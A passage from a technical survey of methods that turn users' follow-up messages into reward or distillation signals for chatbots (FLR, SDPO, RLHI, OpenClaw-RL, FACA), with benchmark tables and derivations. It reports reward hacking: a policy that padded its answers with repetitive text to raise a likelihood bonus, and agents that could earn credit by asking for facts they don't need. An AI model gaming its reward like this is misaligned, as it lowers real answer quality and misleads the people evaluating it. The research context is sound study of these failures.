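Suppose another user asks for an email to a landlord. People seldom tell someone who has drafted an email that it makes perfect sense, so the base rates might be −14.0 for the pleased reply and −15.0 for the displeased one, a difference of only 1.0 point. A good draft raises the pleased reply to −13.6 and lowers the displeased one to −15.4, for a score of 1.8. Answer B, which would wipe the database, scored higher, at 2.5. With the base rates removed, the email scores +0.8 and answer B scores −0.5, so the email ranks higher, as it should.

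| Answer | Score | Due to base rates | Due to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct delete command | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Command without the condition | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Good email to the landlord | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

FLR uses the same 60 replies after every prompt, so anything that doesn't vary with the prompt, such as the number of tokens in a reply, cancels even when comparing answers to different prompts. The part that does vary with the prompt makes those comparisons unreliable. A reward model can similarly add any amount to the scores of all the answers to one prompt, but in FLR the amount depends on the kind of request and how well the scripted replies suit it.

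De Bruyn and colleagues similarly warned that their metric is useful only for comparing systems. The same caution applies when the scored text is an answer instead of a reaction. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the reward for a piece of written reasoning is the log-probability of the known correct answer given that reasoning. For a fixed question and answer, the paper treats a higher value as a sign of better reasoning. A long answer to a hard question would have a low log-probability even after excellent reasoning.

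Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, tested a correction for base rates on FED's data, where base rates should matter because the messages come from different conversations. They scored the scripted reply after the whole conversation, then again with either the earlier messages or the chatbot's latest message left out, and used the differences to isolate the joint effect of the earlier messages and the latest one. This raised FED's average correlation with human ratings over eight qualities from 0.147 to 0.239.

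However, the gain was uneven. The correlation rose from 0.325 to 0.482 for interest and from 0.176 to 0.370 for engagement, but fell slightly for relevance. Some of the gain may also have come because De Bruyn and colleagues more directly removed the log-probability of the rest of the conversation, which FED had included.

### Agreement with recorded judgements

Zhang and colleagues tested FLR on eight collections of answer pairs with a recorded preference, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also measured the linear correlation between scores and ratings on four collections of single answers. The table gives averages over the collections. PairRM, Starling, Prometheus and ArmoRM are evaluators that other researchers trained on judgements by people or by GPT-4.

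| Scorer | Correct on pairs | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's own log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.3% | 0.106 |
| FLR with Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 0.320 |
| PairRM | 65.5% | not tested |
| FLR with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 0.433 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 69.3% | 0.485 |
| FLR with fine-tuned Qwen2 | 70.0% | 0.575 |
| Prometheus-7B | 70.5% | 0.456 |
| FLR with fine-tuned Llama-3 | 71.0% | 0.577 |
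| ArmoRM | 76.3% | 0.496 |

With the same Llama model, scoring the replies instead of the answer raised accuracy on pairs by about ten points. Scoring the answer directly also did poorly with the other three models, with accuracy between 56.7% and 58.5%. On SHP, a large collection, all four models scored between 40% and 46% with this method, worse than guessing. This is probably because an answer's log-probability tends to favour short answers, whatever people preferred. FLR scores the same replies whether the answer is short or long, so the answer's length does not directly affect the sum.

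The averages count each collection equally, though the smallest has 358 pairs and the largest 18,409. If every pair counts equally instead, the answer's own log-probability gets 50.4%, FLR 58.5% and the fine-tuned version 62.8%. SHP and another collection, AlpacaFarm, supply almost three quarters of the pairs, and FLR gets only 57.8% and 56.1% on them, respectively. Its best results are on small collections, with 90.5% on RewardBench's easy chat pairs and 74.6% on MT-Bench. FLR is clearly better than the answer's likelihood under either way of counting, but its margin over guessing depends heavily on the data.

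ArmoRM's average omits Anthropic's helpfulness data because ArmoRM had trained on that collection and scored almost 100% on it. On the remaining seven collections, plain FLR with Llama averages 67.5% and the fine-tuned version 72.2%, so ArmoRM's lead over the fine-tuned version shrinks from 5.3 points to about 4.2. ArmoRM was trained on about a million annotated pairs.

Fine-tuning on the feedback data had mixed results on RewardBench's hard chat pairs. FLR with Llama fell from 63.2% to 55.9%, while FLR with Qwen2 rose from 55.3% to 69.3%. Without fine-tuning, FLR with either model scored higher than two trained evaluators, Starling (40.4%) and PairRM (50.7%), but lower than ArmoRM (76.5%).

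Ratings are a stricter test for FLR in one respect, because they compare answers to different prompts, so the base rates do not cancel. Plain FLR still reached a correlation of 0.433, and the fine-tuned version had the highest average of all the scorers. FLR evidently remained informative despite this problem, though a correction, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, might have improved the results.

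They then used FLR to rank whole models. They averaged the scores of 865 answers from each of 30 chatbots and compared these averages with the chatbots' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The linear correlation was 0.897 for FLR with Llama-3 and 0.909 for ArmoRM. It was only 0.631 for FLR with Qwen2, but fine-tuning raised that to 0.892. The correlations could be this high even if many individual scores were wrong, because averaging 865 scores cancels much of the noise. If the chatbots all answered the same prompts, averaging cancels the base rates too.

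### Why FLR needs both lists

Zhang and colleagues removed categories of replies from the list to see which ones contributed to accuracy. Leaving out the replies about understanding lowered the accuracy on pairs only from 66.4% to 66.3%, while leaving out either of the other two categories lowered it to about 64.6%. The categories may overlap a good deal. De Bruyn and colleagues had found in their early experiments that a remark written for one quality, such as engagement, often tracked a different one better, such as correctness. FLR's three scores could then all measure something like general approval.

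Removing all the positive or all the negative replies did much more damage.

| Replies used | Correct on pairs | Correlation with ratings | Pairs, after fine-tuning | Ratings, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 66.4% | 0.433 | 71.0% | 0.577 |
| Positive only | 54.7% | 0.169 | 67.1% | 0.484 |
| Negative only | 57.5% | −0.118 | 56.3% | −0.034 |

The negative correlation means that complaints were slightly more probable after the better-rated answers. One explanation is that some answers make any comment more likely. For example, ending an answer with "Does that help?" makes both thanks and complaints more likely. If this raises the log-probability of every scripted reply by 1.5, a score based on complaints alone drops by 1.5 and a score based on thanks alone rises by 1.5, although neither change reflects quality. FLR cancels the change by subtracting one list from the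 other.

This would also help to explain why the positive replies do so well on their own after fine-tuning. A model that has learned to give feedback after every answer should vary less in how likely it is to comment. But the negative replies should then have recovered too, and they did not. FED and its successor also found the reverse, that negative remarks were more informative than positive ones. Those studies used small conversational models on casual chat, so there may be no reason to expect the same pattern in chatbots answering instructions.

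### Training a policy on the scores

Zhang and colleagues used FLR's scores to build preference pairs and trained the policy on them with DPO, rather than using the scores as numerical rewards. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and FLR scored them all. The researchers took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, because pairs with nearly equal scores might give the policy an unclear training signal. They discarded ties. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the base rates do not affect which one is preferred.

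Most of the experiments used 100,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset. The policies were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and in the plain version each model scored its own answers. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges the policy's answers to 805 prompts against those of an earlier GPT-4 version. The score is the policy's win rate, statistically adjusted for length because the judge tends to rate long answers higher.

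Llama's win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. On WildBench, another test, the trained model won 57.6% of comparisons with its original version. Its score on FLASK, in which GPT-4 rates answers out of five, fell slightly from 3.76 to 3.72. Qwen2 did not benefit as clearly. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.7% to 28.8%, and its average on a set of general knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 0.639 to 0.632, though it won 55.6% of the WildBench comparisons and gained slightly on FLASK. With KTO, an alternative to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, Qwen2's AlpacaEval win rate fell further, to 26.2%.

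Both policies improved on every test when the researchers switched to the fine-tuned scorer. Qwen2 reached 34.3% on AlpacaEval, but it was then learning from the fine-tuned Llama model's scores, no longer from its own judgements. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate rose by only about one more point, to 34.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same settings to train the Llama policy on pairs that PairRM and ArmoRM had chosen. The next table shows results with prompts from UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is another benchmark that reports win rates.

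| Who or what chose the pairs | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.7% | 20.6% |
| FLR | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| FLR, fine-tuned | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| PairRM | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| ArmoRM | 41.4% | 28.4% |

ArmoRM produced a gain of 12.7 points on AlpacaEval, about three times that of plain FLR and twice that of the fine-tuned version. On Arena-Hard, plain FLR's gain of 1.6 points is within the margin of error of about ±2 points. FLR's gains also came partly from longer answers. The FLR-trained policy's answers were about 9% longer than those of the ArmoRM-trained policy. Adjusting for length lowered the FLR policy's win rate from 34.2% to 32.6% but raised the ArmoRM policy's from 39.1% to 41.4%.

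### Does FLR match strong reward models?

The paper's abstract claims that FLR matches strong reward models trained on large amounts of human or GPT-4 annotation. The tables support a narrower claim for the plain version. With Llama, it is about level with PairRM, GPT-3.5-Turbo used as a judge, and an older Open Assistant reward model, which all score between 65% and 66% on pairs. It is three to four points behind Starling and Prometheus and about nine behind ArmoRM on the collections they share. With Qwen2, it is behind all six.

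The fine-tuned version comes closer to supporting the abstract's claims. It slightly outperforms Starling and Prometheus on pairs and beats every trained model on ratings, but it required 100,000 written critiques and a commercial model to rewrite them. The abstract says the basic method works "without relying on human or commercial LLM-based preference annotations". This is true of the scoring step, though the chatbots that do the scoring had already been trained on human labels. When used to produce training pairs, even the fine-tuned version remained about six points behind ArmoRM on AlpacaEval.

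All these comparisons count an answer as better if a person, or in some collections GPT-4, preferred it or rated it higher. In the tests of trained policies, GPT-4 usually decides. If a labeller overlooked the missing `WHERE` clause and chose answer B, a scorer that noticed the fault would lose a point. The tests therefore measure how well FLR can replace preference labels, but not whether the likelihood of a reply contains information that the labels lack, which is the more interesting possibility for anyone who hopes to learn from users.

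Low agreement with human choices is also less bad than it looks. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no scorer could get close to 100% on data of that kind. ArmoRM and the fine-tuned FLR both get 60.0% on the AlpacaFarm pairs. Either they make much the same mistakes, or the recorded choices are so inconsistent that no scorer could do much better.

### Rewarding the answer's own likelihood

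The answer's log-probability was already a weak way to choose between finished answers. It does more damage as a training target, because training can then push the policy toward text that is easy to predict. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment with this kind of reward on instructions that a program can check. To preserve the general quality of the answers, the researchers gave a bonus to answers that had a high probability under the starting model, provided they passed at least part of the program's check.

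In the usual notation, with $\bar\ell(y\mid x)$ for the answer's average log-probability per token under the starting model, the bonus was

$$\alpha\, e^{\bar\ell(y\mid x)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets its maximum size. Averaging over tokens removes the direct advantage of short answers. The policy found another way to raise the number. Its answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive: the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%. A phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average.

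The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means the probability of a typical token rose from about 22% to 51%. Meanwhile, answer quality, which the bonus was intended to protect, fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on the researchers' measure.

A scripted reply is harder to exploit in this way because its wording is fixed and the policy can't make it more predictable by repeating it. The policy can still learn to give answers that draw approval for the wrong reasons, as Mehri and Eskenazi warned. FLR's experiments offer limited evidence on that risk because they train on a fixed set of pairs rather than optimizing the policy against the score step by step.

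### Later relatives

No independent replication of FLR appears to have come out by December 2026, and the original results come from only two chatbot models, both from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a related method, FLIP, which also needs no preference labels. A model infers the instruction from the answer, and the reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

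If the user wrote "delete inactive accounts from users table" and the model guesses "delete all accounts from users table", five of the six words in each instruction appear in the other, so the reward is 0.83. A guess with "inactive" instead of "all" would score 1. FLIP could therefore catch the fault in answer B, unless the explanation around the command mentions inactive accounts, in which case the model can recover the right instruction from the wrong answer. FLIP involves no reply from a user, real or imagined, so it does not meet the definition of a conversational-likelihood reward.

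*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses FLR directly but uses reactions that occur during a simulated conversation. The agents handle customer-service requests, such as changing a flight booking, over several turns. A language model plays the customer, and with each message it also outputs a hidden label for what the customer is doing, such as confirming a proposal or challenging it. A program converts the label to a reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the agent's preceding turn, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

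Before adding this credit, the program compares it with the reactions at the same point in other attempts at the same task. If the customer asks for clarification there in every attempt, no attempt loses credit. This removes the base rate, much as ranking answers to the same prompt does in FLR. However, the attempts may have diverged by then, so the customer may be reacting to different situations.

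The extra credit raised the average success rate across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest on telecom tasks, which the agents had not seen during this stage of training, but some retail results got worse. When Zhao and colleagues randomized the plus and minus signs for the smaller model, the telecom gain disappeared, so the direction of the reactions mattered.

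## How replies from real or simulated users are turned into a training signal

A scripted reply such as "That makes no sense!" can count against an answer, but it doesn't indicate what to change. Real users are often more specific. If a user responds to the faulty delete command with "that needs a WHERE clause", most chatbots can immediately write a corrected command. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this ability into a training signal, so that the model becomes more likely to include the WHERE clause in its first answer.

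### Scoring an old answer with the reply in view

The method learns from triples $(x, y, o)$ of request, answer and follow-up. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the program records the log-probability of each token.
2. The user sends a follow-up. If the conversation ends instead, the answer produces no training signal.
3. The same model scores the same answer again, this time with the follow-up in its prompt.
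4. Training raises the probability of the tokens that became likelier in step 3 and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

The model doesn't write a second answer, so the signal costs only one extra scoring pass. The model with the follow-up in its prompt is called the hindsight policy, $\pi(\cdot\mid x,o)$. For token $y_i$ of the answer, the training signal is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

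where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the token's advantage, the number that determines how hard training pushes the token up or down. Adding up the advantages gives the hindsight log-ratio of the whole answer.

In the delete example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to ending the command after `DELETE FROM users`, but only 0.01 when its prompt includes "that needs a WHERE clause". The token that ends the command then has an advantage of $\ln(0.01/0.1)$, or −2.3. The earlier tokens are almost certain with either prompt, so their advantages are near zero. Training therefore acts mainly on the token where the command went wrong, whereas a reward for the whole answer would treat every token alike.

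Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, often larger, model. Here the model imitates itself given more information, so this is called self-distillation. The loss is the KL divergence between the ordinary policy and the hindsight policy at each token, with the hindsight policy held fixed during each update. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that using $A_i$ as an advantage gives the same update on average. They call the method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), after an earlier version that learned from feedback such as test results.

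The prompt's wording matters a great deal. The template places the follow-up right after the user's original request, introduces it as a future message from the user, and adds the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The model then scores its old answer as if it were about to write that answer with the follow-up as guidance.

### The hindsight log-ratio under Bayes' rule

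Suppose that all these probabilities came from a single joint distribution over answers and the replies to them. One can split that distribution in two ways, starting either with the answer or with the reply:

$$p(y,o\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)=p(o\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,o)$$

Dividing both products by $\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\log p(o\mid x,y)-\log p(o\mid x)$$

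The left side is the hindsight log-ratio, which scores the answer given the reply. The right side scores the reply given the answer, as the reply's log-probability after this answer minus its baseline log-probability for the prompt. If the assumption holds, the two scores are equal.

*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this identity for single tokens. Each token's advantage is how much the token makes the feedback easier to predict, and these advantages sum to the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the feedback. The paper presents the joint distribution as an interpretation, because training does not guarantee that the two scoring passes are consistent with one.

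Taken literally, the identity would reward bad answers. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". Suppose the model writes the long answer half the time and just "YES" the other half, and the complaint follows 2% of the long answers but 0.001% of the short ones.

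| Answer | Probability of the complaint | Log-ratio under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| "YES, water is wet." | 2% | +0.69 |
| "YES" | 0.001% | −6.91 |

The base rate of the complaint is about 1%. The long answer doubles it, so that answer gets a positive score, while the answer the user wanted gets a very negative one. These scores are sound for inferring what the model said, since anyone who overheard only the complaint should conclude that the model had rambled, but using them as rewards would teach the model to ramble.

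SDPO avoids this because the template presents the message as guidance for an answer the model has not yet written. A model that has learned to follow instructions should then give less probability to the words after "YES". In another example that supports this explanation, a user asks for an email draft to be rewritten in a formal tone. This request is more likely after an informal draft, so Bayes' rule would favour the informal words. But when Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the advantages with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" all had large negative values.

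The identity does hold under a different joint distribution, in which the message comes before the answer as an instruction. But $p(o\mid x,y)$ is then the probability that someone who received this answer had asked for $o$, so it no longer predicts how users react.

In FLR, people set the sign of the training signal by hand when they sorted 60 replies into a positive and a negative list. SDPO needs no lists and can use any message, but the sign of its signal depends on the template and on how well the model responds to correction. Both were in place before the user wrote anything, and the model's ability to respond to correction came from earlier training, some of it on human examples and preferences.

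### The user's reward in theory

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, their Proposition 3.1, that SDPO implicitly maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. It rests on three assumptions:

- The user has a hidden reward $r(x,y,o)$ and favours replies with a higher reward: $p(o\mid x,y)=p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}/Z(x,y)$.
- The hindsight policy is a Bayesian posterior: $\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$.
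- The reward of an answer, $r(x,y)$, is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the replies that the answer receives.

Under these assumptions, the average hindsight log-ratio of an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z(x,y)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y,o)}$ over the replies that are usual for the prompt. The paper treats the last term as a normalisation.

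The term $\log Z(x,y)$ can't be ignored, because it depends on the answer. In DPO, the corresponding term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Suppose one answer is worth an extra point to the user whatever they write next. Then $r(x,y)$ and $\log Z(x,y)$ both rise by 1, and the log-ratio stays the same. The right-hand side equals the KL divergence between the replies this answer gets and the replies usual for the prompt. It measures how distinctive the replies are, so an answer that reliably provokes complaints can score as high as one that reliably earns thanks.

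The second assumption is the same literal reading that gives complaints the wrong sign, so the proposition describes a different procedure from the one that lowered the probability of "Hey". Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions "clearly idealized" and offer the result as an intuition, so the case for SDPO depends on its experiments.

### Training on logged conversations

The main experiments used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. About 6,000 contained no follow-up, and the other 14,000 gave around 50,000 triples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in training had to score text they had not written. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the method compared with learning from a model's own conversations.

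The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. One Arena-Hard column covers difficult prompts, mainly in mathematics and coding, and the other covers creative writing.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult | Arena-Hard, creative | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
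| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| after WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| after unfiltered WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| after WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, though mostly by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The second also gained 1.8 points on creative writing, but both versions' other scores barely changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the starting model can reliably interpret follow-ups. That would make sense if the sign of the signal depends on how the model interprets them, but four models are too few to establish it.

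SDPO needs no labels, but much of its benefit comes from filtering the training data for user feedback. WildFeedback keeps roughly 3% of WildChat, selecting conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction, corrected something or asked for a revision. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on difficult prompts fell below its starting level.

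Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and lowered its IFEval score to 73.2, so the improvement did not come from copying those answers. Many of the answers came from older models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. SDPO can learn from a bad answer because it can lower the probability of particular tokens.

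Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the answer. In one example, a user who has received an email draft asks what 27 × 4 is, and the advantages of the email's tokens are all close to zero. A change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, as if moving on were mild approval. These observations come from heatmaps of a few dozen conversations, and how much noise the method can tolerate is disputed.

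### Adapting to one simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO can adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B, who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with its original version, and after 200 it won more than 95%. It did as well as or better than the original model with the user's preferences in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted to the new ones.

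In a longer run, Qwen3-8B was trained on three compatible user preferences, one after another, for 500 interactions each: fewer emojis, less filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. It kept the earlier habits while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the user because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had become too unreliable for this.

These conditions were about as favourable as possible. The simulated user was told to comment briefly on the answer, only with regard to the profile, and never to change the subject. The same model then judged the results using the same profile, and was told to ignore factual accuracy. The experiments show that SDPO can learn a clear, consistent style preference very quickly, but they provide no evidence on whether it would learn that a command deletes too much.

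### From a raw message to a usable correction

A user who writes "it deleted everything!" reports the failure but doesn't explain it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) calls such raw failure signals diagnostic rather than instructional. When the model had no successful attempts at the same task to learn from, training on these signals with ordinary SDPO made it worse. Performance recovered when the model first had to explain which decision had caused the failure, and then used that explanation for the distillation.

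More precise feedback also helps. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared learning from a reference solution with learning from a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning. Scores were 5.3 points higher with the critique, apparently because it changed the model's probabilities only where the reasoning had failed. A follow-up that names the missing `WHERE` clause resembles that kind of critique much more than a bare "wrong" does.

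A follow-up may also ask for something new. If a user requests a friendly email and then wants a formal version, the first draft wasn't a mistake. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore introduces SLIFT, a method that sorts the pieces of each follow-up into corrections, added specifications and pieces with nothing to learn from. It trains on the first two kinds separately and drops the third. Two different starting models, trained on logged conversations, scored higher on AlpacaEval and IFEval with SLIFT than with SDPO. Sorting the pieces without looking at the original request caused some of the largest drops in score, which fits the idea that the same words can be a correction in one conversation and a new request in another.

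Shen and colleagues studied another weakness of the log-ratio. It rewards whatever makes the feedback predictable, so it can reward habits that have little to do with the request. In a coding example, the token "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, called CREDIT, scores the same answer and feedback again beside an unrelated problem. It treats tokens that remain likely there as generic and subtracts a tenth of their log-probability from the reward. Over five tests of science and tool use, this raised the average score of an Olmo3 model from 63.8 to 68.2 and that of Qwen3-8B from 66.0 to 67.0. Subtracting half also weakened the useful signal, and it lowered the score in a separate coding test. The feedback in these experiments consisted of correct answers, expected tool calls and test results,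 so it is unclear how much CREDIT would help with messages from users.

The likelihood of the reply can also serve as a training objective for the policy itself. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained models to predict the feedback that followed each of their actions while also using that feedback for self-distillation. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the success rate on simulated retail customer service 6.4 points above that of SDPO. The prediction task avoids the sign problem because it teaches the model only what follows an action, not whether to repeat it. The separate distillation step changes how the model acts.

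### Turning follow-ups into rewritten answers

Other methods use a follow-up to create data for ordinary preference training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, uses the messages in WildChat that retry a request with some feedback, about a quarter of all user messages. A model rewrites its earlier answer in light of the feedback. The rewrite is paired with the original and marked as better, and the policy is trained on the pair with DPO. For the delete command, the pair would be B and a version with the condition restored. The user has in effect supplied the label, although they saw only one of the two answers.

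The researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A second version doesn't need a follow-up. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a "persona", such as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. The policy writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and DPO trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Training on the rewritten answers also uses these personas.

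For evaluation, a language model used the histories of 100 users to judge whether each would prefer the trained model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones. The next table includes two comparison methods that leave out user-specific information.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wins against ChatGPT, as judged for each user | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
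| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The guided rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, while rewrites that ignored the feedback raised it by 13.8. Using the feedback therefore added 5.7 points, and only half a point on AlpacaEval. That is still worthwhile, especially for personalisation, but most of the improvement didn't require users' follow-ups. In a separate study, ten people preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

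A reward model also filtered the pairs, removing any in which it scored the rewrite below the original. Without this filter, the gain on the user-based test was only 2.5 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that interaction data is too noisy to use unfiltered. But a reward model of this kind usually learns from preference labels, so the method supplements RLHF more than it replaces it.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit the surrounding conversation. This may also have weakened the feedback, because a complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not apply as well to Llama's.

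RLHI also worked for mathematics, where simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a solution without correcting it. Human annotators had already marked the mistakes, and the simulated users' feedback was based on those marks. Training on 10,000 such conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Votes and hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts both a vote and a hint from the message that follows an answer. It trains OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on people's computers, while people use it. An LLM judge reads each answer with the next message and votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for the whole answer. If the message contains a real correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as an instruction to check a file first. The policy then scores its old answer with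 the hint in its prompt, much as in SDPO.

In this design, the judge explicitly labels a message as good or bad news, so the sign of the vote doesn't depend on the policy interpreting the message correctly, though the judge can still be wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a small model that learns from its users, recommends ignoring unclear reactions and trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result. By that rule, a user's thanks for a delete command they haven't run yet should count as 0.

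Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. The table shows how many sessions passed before the model's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row. Mem0 stores notes about the user and leaves the model unchanged.

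| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints carry more information than votes, but hints alone took about twice as long in the shared setting, probably because many messages contain no correction. Combining the two was fastest, but when each user had a separate model, it was no better than keeping notes. The preferences were also very simple. The researchers checked them by looking for bold text and numbered lists, answers of at least 100 tokens, or phrases such as "well done!".

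The quality of the hint also mattered. To keep training stable, the system generates several hints and chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. In a test with a larger model, choosing a hint at random took 16.1 sessions, slightly more than using votes alone. The system also limits how much a hint can change any token's log-probability. The limit was 1 in the experiments with simulated users, so the advantage of −2.3 for ending the delete command early would count as −1.

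*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) supports combining the two kinds of signal. Its agents learned from shoppers' behaviour through a reward and from their corrections through distillation. Each signal improved a different part of the agent's work, and training on behaviour first and corrections second gave the best results.

### Assigning credit within a conversation

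A complaint does not always show which part of a system failed. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* addresses this problem in an assistant that retrieves notes about a user's preferences before it answers. The language model stays fixed, and the keyword score of the user's next message adjusts only how the assistant selects notes. If the user complains when no relevant note was retrieved, the complaint counts against the selection with a weight of 0.9. If a relevant note was retrieved, the weight is 0.2, because the fault probably lay in the model's answer. Without this weighting, the learned preferences drifted badly.

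Zhao and colleagues face a similar problem with their customer-service agents, whose tasks can take a dozen messages or more. Ordinary training penalizes every step of a failed attempt equally, including the useful ones. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), adjusts the penalty according to the simulated customer's reactions. Each reaction applies to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message.

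The table shows the value that FACA gives to each of the simulator's hidden labels.

| What the customer does next | Value |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposed action | +1 |
| Ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
| Supplies a fact the agent asked for | +1 |
| Stays vague, or the label is invalid | 0 |
| Asks the agent to explain | −1 |
| Challenges the proposed solution | −1 |
| Changes their mind | −1 |

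The values are meant to show whether the conversation is progressing, not whether the customer is happy or the agent is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the values can mislead. For example, a customer may challenge a correct refusal, and an agent can receive +1s by asking for facts it doesn't need.

FACA combines this value with the final result. For each task, the agent makes eight attempts. Let $R_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $f_{k,q}$ be the value of the reaction to its $q$th step. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage is

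$$A_{k,q}=\frac{R_k-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}+\lambda\,\frac{f_{k,q}-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the attempts at that task, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, and at the third step six customers confirm while two challenge the agent. In a failed attempt, the final result contributes −0.58 to every step. If the customer confirmed at the third step, that step receives +0.29, which halves its blame to −0.29. If the customer challenged it, the step receives −0.87, for a total of −1.44.

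The reactions also help when all eight attempts at a task succeed or all eight fail. The first term is then zero for every attempt, so ordinary training gets no signal from the task. This happened in 39% of groups of attempts for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

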